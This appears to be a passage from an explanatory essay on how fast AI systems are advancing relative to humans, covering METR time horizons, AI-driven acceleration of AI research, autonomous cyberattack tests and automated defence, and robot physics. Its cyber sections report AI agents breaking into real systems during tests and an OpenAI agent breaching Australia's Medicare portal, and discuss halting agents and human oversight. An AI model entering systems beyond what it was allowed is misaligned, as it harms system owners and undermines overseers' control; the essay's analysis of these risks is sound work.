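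Their result is more of a problem for forecasts. The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. Time horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement if there is another flat stretch in difficulty between a week and a month, or stall even while models keep getting better if difficulty climbs steeply there.

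### Success half the time and success on real work

A 50% time horizon is a poor guide to what people can safely hand over to an AI, because the AI fails about half of the tasks of that length. METR also publishes 80% time horizons, which are much shorter. In the invented example, the agent's time horizon is 60 minutes at 50% reliability, 15 minutes at 80%, and 36 seconds at 99%.

Requiring a higher success rate shortens the time horizon but doesn't necessarily slow its growth. If β stays the same from one model to the next, the 80% time horizon stays the same fraction of the 50% one, and both double at the same rate. METR finds that the two trends are very similar, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. It hasn't measured a 99% time horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to any faulty ones.

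Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that even the 80% figures are far too high for real work. He compares them with data on how AI performs on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. By his reconstruction, the best model in September 2026 would have had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. He calculates that this is 133 times the time horizon for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one at Google (about 9 minutes). He also finds that the time horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

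Naam derived his 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, not from a METR measurement. When he compares the same models on both sides, the ratios drop to 33 and 41. Some real assignments may also be impossible for anyone to complete, an objection he discusses, and four months is a short time for judging a growth rate. But a 33-fold gap is more than five doublings, too large for errors in METR's human completion times to explain. Most of it probably comes from the difference between test tasks and ordinary work.

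METR largely agrees that its tasks differ from most jobs. The tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and results that no program can check. METR compares its two-hour tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and an employee who knows the project might do that work faster. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests. In Epoch AI's trial, no leading model met its standard for an employee, which is consistent with METR's findings.

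METR also found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, but with very different time horizons, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A time horizon has little meaning, however good the model is, if the time people need for a task doesn't predict whether the AI will succeed. When METR tested models on understanding videos, human time was a poor predictor of success. Nguyen and Fithian report that Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of tasks from the wider economy.

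### What is growing exponentially

There is strong evidence that time horizons have grown exponentially on self-contained software tasks that a program can score. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and with a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, using models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. Growth has since sped up, and the trend still appears with the new tasks and in outside reanalyses. Growth could still level off eventually, because the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential.

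The exponential appears only when we measure progress in human hours. If we instead track the success rate on one task, we get an S-curve. On the success curve from the example, a model with a one-hour time horizon completes a four-hour task 20% of the time. Successive doublings of the time horizon raise that rate to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%, and it can never exceed 100%. The time horizon keeps growing because longer tasks become feasible as success rates on shorter ones approach that limit.

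The growth in time horizons is also not yet growth in a machine lead, because machines are still behind people on this measure. People carry out projects that last a year, or about 2,000 working hours, which is 50 times the time horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra. The ratio between the two has been shrinking exponentially. An agent that works several times faster than a person gains nothing from its speed on a task it can't finish, so each doubling of the time horizon expands the range of work in which that speed is useful.

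AI would need between five and six more doublings to finish a year-long project. If the trend continues for tasks of that length, those doublings would take about 20 months at the rate reported in November 2026, or three years at the average rate since 2019. Confirming that AI could finish such a project would be slow and expensive by METR's usual method, because several people would each have to spend about a year on the same task.

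## AI research done by AI

AI companies now hand much of their own research to AI agents. Better AI could speed up research, which would then produce better AI sooner, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. If this raises the growth rate, each doubling could take less time than the last, and the machines' lead would grow faster than exponentially.

The relevant measure is the pace of AI progress, usually expressed as the ratio of the pace with AI's help to the pace before AI helped much.

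### The feedback equation

Let *A* be the amount of research work that AI can do on a fixed set of chips, and suppose that AI already does most of the research. In a simple model, the growth rate of *A* depends on *A* itself:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^*s*

Here *c* is a constant. Every time *A* doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^*s*, so the outcome depends on whether *s* is above, at or below zero. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

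| Type of growth | *s* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway | 0.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months |
| Steady exponential | 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fading | −0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 48 months |

In the runaway case, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That is physically impossible, so some limit would have to end the runaway first. In the fading case, AI keeps improving, but its line on a logarithmic chart gets flatter.

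Two effects determine *s*. Doubling research labour speeds up research by a factor of 2^*b*, where *b* is probably less than 1 because experiments need computing power as well as labour. Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. If each doubling of *A* makes further progress 2^*d* times as hard, then *s* = *b* − *d*. One forecaster estimates *b* at 0.55, in which case growth runs away only if *d* is below 0.55.

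### Developers who were slower with AI

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools for each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

The result was puzzling because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, had a time horizon of about an hour, and many of the trial's tasks took people about that long. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggested that part of the explanation was the difference between ordinary work and tasks that a program can score.

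In February 2026 METR reported that newer models materially speed developers up, reversing the earlier slowdown. It also stopped trusting the design of its trial, because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. If they held back the work where AI helped most, the true speedup was larger than the measured one.

The developers' misjudgment in 2025 is still relevant because many later figures are self-reports. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. Respondents retrospectively estimated a 1.3-fold change for March 2025, around the time METR's trial found a slowdown. The survey respondents and trial participants were different people doing different work, but the contrast suggests the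 respondents overestimated. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest answers of any group.

Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median researcher at Anthropic felt twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and that staff reported an average fourfold increase with the later Claude Mythos Preview. Todd thinks productivity is rising fast but doubts that the gains are that large.

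Anthropic also reports that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Its *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled how much a researcher gets done, if a line of code is worth as much as before.

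The argument rules out a strict bottleneck, in which every piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day on each. If coding became instant, the researcher could finish twice as much research, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that researchers are using extra code in place of other work, or that much of the new code is worth less. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about the conclusion, and the second explanation is hard to rule out by counting lines of code.

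### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI has a more direct measure, the share of its researchers' real assignments that agents complete without human help. It published new estimates on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026), which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises:

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
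|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs for problems, but only 25% of assignments to write inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

OpenAI had explained its scoring in a September report with the same main title. The tasks came from researchers' everyday sessions with coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and plotted a success rate only when there were at least 50 sessions from at least 50 people. It used an updated method for the November comparison, so the two reports' success rates aren't directly comparable.

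This sample has the advantage of being real work, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, success rates would rise even if the agents did not improve. According to the September report, however, researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would hide some of the improvement.

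Based on these figures, a rough estimate is that the 50% time horizon on these tasks rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. This assumes that success falls with task length as it does on METR's curve, and that typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's own tasks, but it is much shorter than the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. The estimate could easily be off, because it uses only two data points for each month, and the growth it implies is much faster than Naam found.

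Amdahl's law shows why the uneven success rates matter. Suppose that people used to spend half of a project's time monitoring training runs and half writing serving code. Agents now try everything first, in negligible time, and people redo whatever the agents get wrong. The share of the original human time that remains is:

0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.48

The project therefore goes 1/0.48 = 2.1 times as fast. Perfect monitoring would raise this only to 2.7, because the serving code would still take people three quarters as long as before. Raising the success rate for serving code to 79% would make the project 4.8 times as fast as it was originally.

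Checking the agents' work takes time too. If people spend a tenth of each task's original time on review, the project goes only 1.7 times as fast. Even agents that never failed could make it at most ten times as fast. Besides reviewing work, OpenAI's researchers stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report.

People also still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, even though by mid-August they were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Models are getting better at judgment, at least on METR's test-design task. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

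### METR's study of Anthropic

AI may not improve faster even if researchers finish more tasks. METR therefore tried to measure the pace of improvement directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

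METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. When scores on such an index rise at a steady rate, time horizons double at roughly regular intervals, so if scores rise twice as fast, time horizons double in about half the time.

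| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other developers do.

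Much of the evidence for a change of pace comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be read as an unchanged trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

Outsiders can't check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the deleted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment for the work, but it acknowledges that it could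 lose access to companies if it criticises their redactions.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

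The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold.

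### How much of the speedup AI caused

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks factors other than AI helped in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of training a model. The feedback equation assumes that AI does most of the research, and Anthropic had not reached that stage.

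The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, has a different explanation. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new level. Anthropic's pace didn't roughly double until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the change at OpenAI, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may have got the same benefit later, by doing its own large-scale reasoning training.

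If that is right, each company's growth rate jumped once, and growth has been exponential again since then. The public scores fit this account about as well as they fit METR's. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but most of it is redacted.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helped but gives much of the credit to R&D compute, the chips that run experiments to test researchers' ideas. The argument uses a formula from the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt:

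pace of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If R&D compute stayed the same, labour would have to grow 3.5-fold to double the pace. But a company whose researchers have more ideas to test has good reason to buy more chips. If labour and R&D compute both double, the pace doubles, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Some of that labour may come from new hires, and Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

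The same formula gives a smaller effect at OpenAI. EconoTimes reports a survey in which the median researcher there would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. Losing 30% of compute would slow progress by 15%, and losing 40% of staff would slow it by 24%. If those were the most the researcher would give up, the agents made research only 17% to 32% faster. That is well short of a doubling, though the question was hypothetical and the exponents are uncertain.

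### Whether computing power will hold research back

The dispute about the future is mostly about how well extra labour can make up for scarce computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, neither input can replace the other at all. At σ = 1, Greenblatt's formula applies, and enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. If compute stays fixed and labour grows by a factor of *L*, the pace for other values of σ is:

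pace = (0.55 × *L*^ρ + 0.45)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

| Elasticity σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5× | 45× | no limit |
| 0.8 | 3.0× | 11× | 24× |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2.2× | 2.2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

The first two rows are nearly the same with ten times the labour, but differ by a factor of four with a thousand times. Early results are therefore weak evidence of how far AI labour alone could speed up research. When σ is below 1, the parameter *b* in the feedback equation shrinks toward zero as labour grows, so even a small *d* eventually turns runaway growth into fading growth.

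Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's study persuaded him that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought. On the second, he argues that more labour has already doubled the pace without running into a compute shortage, and that this rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse.

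That argument excludes a ceiling below 2, such as the one at σ = 0, but it doesn't exclude σ = 0.5, where the ceiling is only slightly higher. Tadepalli's point weakens it further, because if Anthropic's R&D compute grew along with its labour, the doubling doesn't show what labour could do alone. Davidson himself thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later. He calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable", meaning one in which progress keeps accelerating once AI does all the research. He adds that some improvements to AI may work only in larger models, so finding them would require larger training runs.

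OpenAI's records show how much its researchers want computing power. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the chips allocated to experiments with them fell by 59% the following week. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, because they quickly increased their use of chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the decline.

Training runs also take time. If a new model takes a year to develop, including three months for a final training run that can't be shortened, even infinitely fast research would produce at most four models a year. The limit is less rigid in practice than in this example, because more chips can shorten some runs and developers can improve a model after its main training.

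*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence because METR saw data that outsiders have not seen, although Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

Forecasters who expect the feedback to strengthen predict very fast change. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz also thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. If METR is right, that careful forecast was too low.

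Cotra's extrapolation requires the pace to keep rising, but it has risen only once in the data so far. If Anthropic's models gain about as many points per year in 2027 as they have since October 2025, growth will still be exponential, with a shorter doubling time than before. A second large increase in the pace, without a matching increase in R&D compute, would be much stronger evidence of runaway growth.

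## Computer attack and defence

Intruders and defenders in a computer network both act through software, so neither has to wait for a model to be trained or a machine part to move. Investigators can time both sides from computer logs. The relevant measure is latency, so the gap is the time people take to notice and respond divided by the time an attack takes to advance.

### Break-ins in 2025

Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for victims, publishes such times every year. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of its investigations in 2025. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move onto a second machine.

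| What the figure measures | Earlier | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off from the group that breaks in to a second group (median) | more than 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds | over 1,300 times shorter |
| Breakout by criminal groups (average) | 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes | 1.65 times shorter |
| Time until someone detects the intruder (median) | 146 days (2015), 11 days (2024) | 14 days | 10 times shorter since 2015, but 27% longer since 2024 |
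| First attack through a flaw, counted from the release of its patch (mean) | – | −7 days | – |

The hand-off time fell most. Some criminal groups specialise in getting into networks and pass their access to others, who do the damage. The first group increasingly sets up the second group's software during the original break-in, which has removed most of the wait. The resulting 1,300-fold drop is about ten halvings in three years, but it can't be repeated, and nobody in the chain works 1,300 times faster.

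CrowdStrike reports that breakout, an intruder's move from the first compromised machine to others, became 65% faster in 2025, which implies that it fell from about 48 minutes to about 29. At that rate breakout time would halve every 17 months, though one year's change is weak evidence of a trend. The fastest case it reports took 27 seconds, so software probably carried out most of the steps.

Detection improved much more slowly and then got worse. Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* gives a median detection time of 146 days for 2015, so the time halved about every 2.4 years until 2024. Mandiant attributes the recent rise to intruders hiding in equipment at the edge of networks, where monitoring is poor. In espionage cases the median was 122 days.

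Better defence may not explain all of the earlier improvement. Briefly reports that victims found 52% of the 2025 break-ins themselves and heard about another 34% from an outside organisation. They presumably learned of the other 14% from the attackers, for example through a ransom demand. Detection time falls when attackers demand money sooner, even if defences are no better.

Dividing detection time by breakout time gives a ratio of about 330 in 2024 and 700 in 2025. The ratio roughly doubled in a year, but the two times come from different companies' customers, and one is a median while the other is an average. The data also include espionage, in which intruders have no reason to move quickly.

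The last row of the table has no meaningful ratio because, on average, attackers began using a flaw an estimated seven days before the software's maker released a patch. A company that installed every patch within a second would still have been a week late for the average flaw in this group. Attackers who find a flaw that early aren't responding to its publication, so their head start depends on how well they search for flaws.

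These figures mostly describe people using software. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. CrowdStrike gives AI a larger role, saying that attackers of every kind used it throughout the year to speed up their work. Both companies sell protection against such attacks. On either account, 29 minutes is a better baseline for a human-led attack than for an autonomous one.

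### The AI Security Institute's tests

The best measurements of autonomous attacks come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the UK government. It gives models short, self-contained security tasks and calculates a time horizon, much as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the time horizon for cyber tasks has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's estimate in November 2025 was eight months. Over a year, the time horizon would grow 5.9-fold at the faster rate and 2.8-fold at the slower one. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

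Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results marked a new trend or a single jump, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, without a limit, the models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

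According to Digital Today, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 solved one task in 10 minutes 22 seconds and that the same task could take a human expert about 12 hours. That is a gap ratio of about 70, though for only one task.

AISI's larger tests are cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. The Decoder reports that the 32 steps of one range, The Last Ones, would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI announced that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that range. A later version of the model was the first to complete a second range, Cooling Tower.

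Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December, is much harder than the earlier ranges. Unlike them, it has no deliberate weak path for models to find. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design.

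| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

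GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run was 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor's and cost 61% less. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

The success rates can't show exponential growth, because they went from zero to 100% between one model and the next and can't rise further. The times could show it if AISI ran several more generations of models on the same network, but so far they show only one improvement, between two closely related models.

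Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict what the public version will do, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In the earlier ranges, models started with network access and AISI did not penalise them for setting off alarms.

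The most important limitation of these tests is that the ranges have no active defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took fifteen hours, and a competent team might detect a noisy attack and stop it within the first hour. But the median break-in that Mandiant investigated went undetected for 14 days, 22 times as long as that run. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would show how often a model finishes before it is detected.

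The price of such attacks is also falling. According to The Decoder, a 100-million-token run on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones. AISI warns that this lag doesn't predict how soon they will match the jump that came with Mythos Preview.

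### Attacks on real networks in 2026

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, models from four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) accidentally broke into real systems during security tests, mostly using basic methods.

Criminal use took longer to show up. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation in early November (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

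The two statements are compatible if AI-assisted attacks have partly replaced other attacks, or if the NCSC received the reports late. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. The tools made attacks faster and cheaper, and let attackers keep trying for longer. So far, the effect outside the laboratory is mainly on how much attackers can do in a given time. The NCSC has given no figures from which to calculate a growth rate.

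### Defenders automate too

Defenders can use AI too, and they have done well at finding and fixing flaws. In a 2016 competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, machines found, exploited and patched flaws within seconds. In its 2025 competition, automated systems, again without human help, found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that they produced acceptable patches for 68% of those, at an average of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them.

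By autumn 2026 this was happening on a much larger scale. Major software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in a month. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, credits AI with finding and fixing flaws faster than ever.

A patch protects a system only once its owner installs it, and installation is harder to automate. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that AI helps attackers more because an attack clearly either works or fails, and attackers lose little when one fails. Defenders often can't tell whether an action has worked, and they are acting on the live systems they are trying to protect. A bad patch can cut off every employee who works from home. Martin quotes Chismon as saying that company boards would see little difference between such an outage and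 an attack.

METR's results support the first half of the argument, since models improve fastest at work that a program can check. The second half is about responsibility, which better models won't necessarily change. Chismon says agentic defence "will take time, effort, and research".

Automated defence can also fail in the same places as the software it protects. Let *b* be the chance that an AI writes a flaw into a program and *t* the chance that an automated checker misses it. Both vary from program to program. Ghanem writes the share of programs with an undetected flaw as:

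average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when programs that are hard for the writer are also hard for the checker. Suppose the writer's chance of introducing a flaw and the checker's chance of missing it are both 18% for half of all programs and 2% for the rest, so that each averages 10%. If the errors were unrelated, 1% of programs would have an undetected flaw. Here the figure is (0.18² + 0.02²)/2, or 1.64%.

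Ghanem expects more such overlap when models from the same family write, defend and test the code, because they learned from the same data. Researchers have measured correlated errors between pairs of models, but not yet across all three roles. Running the same checker faster does not reduce the problem, but adding a different kind of check, such as a mathematical proof, does so for the flaws it covers.

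### Actions approved in advance

An automated defence can respond within seconds if people decide beforehand what triggers it, what it may do and within what limits, as they do with circuit breakers in financial markets. For example, a company might let its software disconnect laptops that show certain signs of intrusion, up to 50 at a time and for no more than an hour each, but require a person's approval before it disconnects the payroll server.

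DIGIT describes NCSC guidance that distinguishes three arrangements: people can approve each action before it happens, watch and intervene, or let the system run without review. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight together with limits that the technology enforces. With a rule like the one for laptops, a person still chooses the rule but isn't involved in each response.

A simple model shows how much damage a fast response can prevent. Suppose an intruder doubles the number of machines it controls in each breakout time, and a person responds after eight hours. At 48 minutes per doubling, the intruder controls 1,024 machines by then. At 29 minutes it controls about 96,000, more than most companies own. If software responds within a second, the intruder is still on the first machine. Most intruders do not spread so regularly, but the model shows why even a modest gain in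 an attacker's speed can make a response that used to be fast enough too slow. This problem underlies Sandberg's cybernetic gaps.

The damage from false alarms limits such rules. Suppose a company has 10,000 laptops, and its software wrongly disconnects one in a thousand of them each day for an hour. The company loses ten hours of work a day, which it may well accept. If the same rule, with the same error rate, covers a server that all 10,000 employees need, it will wrongly disconnect the server once in a thousand days on average, losing 10,000 hours of work each time. The average loss is still ten hours a day, but it comes from occasional outages that stop the whole company.

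Chismon's criteria for automation reflect this difference. According to Martin, they are an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Ghanem's list overlaps with Chismon's but adds how urgent the action is, how easily someone can verify the result, and how exposed the system is to an adversary. That exposure matters because an attacker who knows the rule may be able to trigger it deliberately, so that the defence causes the outage.

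Advance approval therefore closes the gap in response time for narrow, reversible actions, but people still need time to write and revise the rules. If a company reviews its rules once a year and AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months continues, the tasks that attacking models can complete will be about six times as long by the next review. Even with monthly reviews, the tasks would grow 16% longer between reviews, and someone would have to notice which rules no longer worked.

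Faster review also won't help with actions too consequential to approve without understanding them. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a plan for AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough for these systems.

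### Stopping an agent and reporting what it did

Stopping a machine can be quick. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the NCSC advises every organisation that uses agents to keep a way to shut them down in an emergency.

Thirty-five seconds is less than a thousandth of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, but longer than the fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded. A model writing at 85 tokens per second would produce about 3,000 more tokens in that time. The 35 seconds are measured from the order to stop, so they exclude the time someone needs to notice a problem and decide to act.

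The rest of an institution's response can take far longer. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the Australian government learned of it only in September. The delay was at least 63 days (30 June to 1 September), about 155,000 times as long as the 35-second halt. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

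The ratio compares two different jobs, since telling a government about a breach involves investigators, lawyers and executives, and stopping a program does not. But Australian officials could not check their own systems or warn anyone until they knew about the breach. A company could also decide in advance to report such breaches, by committing to tell a system's owner within a day of finding out that its agents had entered the system. This would remove the time spent deciding whether to report, but not the time before anyone at the company noticed.

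## Robots and driverless cars

Unlike a program breaking into a network, a robot has to move its own arm and usually an object as well. Contests give the clearest measure of a robot's lead over humans, where the gap ratio is the human's finishing time divided by the machine's. For driverless cars, the best measure is the human crash rate divided by the machine's.

### Why a faster mind does not make a faster body

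Sending a command to a moving part at distance *L* and getting a signal back takes 2*L*/*v* seconds, where *v* is the speed of the signal. For a hand at the end of a one-metre arm, with signals at 70% of the speed of light, that is about 10 nanoseconds. Signal delay limits trading between cities, but distances inside a robot are too short for it to be an obstacle. However, a processor running at rate *f* goes through 2*Lf*/*v* cycles in that time, so a faster processor waits more cycles for the same signal.

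The moving part is much slower than the signal. Sandberg points out that in many physical systems the response time is proportional to size, so a part twice as long takes about twice as long to respond. Even small parts are slow compared with a computer. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a racing drone with propellers 13 cm across. The paper's simulation uses a motor response time of 25 ms, which is how long a motor takes to get about two thirds of the way to a new speed. A 1 GHz processor goes through 25 million clock cycles in that time.

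Moving faster also takes much more energy. Suppose a robot arm moves a 1 kg object half a metre, speeding up for half the time and braking for the other half. If the time is halved, the speed doubles. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the arm needs four times the energy. It must deliver that energy in half the time, which takes eight times the power.

| Time for the movement | Top speed | Energy | Motor power | Acceleration |
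|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 2 m/s | 2 joules | 8 watts | 0.8 g |
| 250 ms | 4 m/s | 8 joules | 64 watts | 3.3 g |
| 50 ms | 20 m/s | 200 joules | 8 kilowatts | 82 g |
| 5 ms | 200 m/s | 20,000 joules | 8 megawatts | 8,200 g |

The arm in the last row moves 100 times as fast as the arm in the first and needs about as much power as a high-speed train. The table also leaves out the arm's own weight. One reader of Critch's argument about speed likewise objected that a military drone would need at least 10,000 times the energy to move 100 times as fast.

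Because of this cubic relationship, halving the time for this movement takes eight times the power, so engineers gain relatively little speed by improving a machine's motors. If motors doubled in power every year without getting heavier, the time would halve only once every three years.

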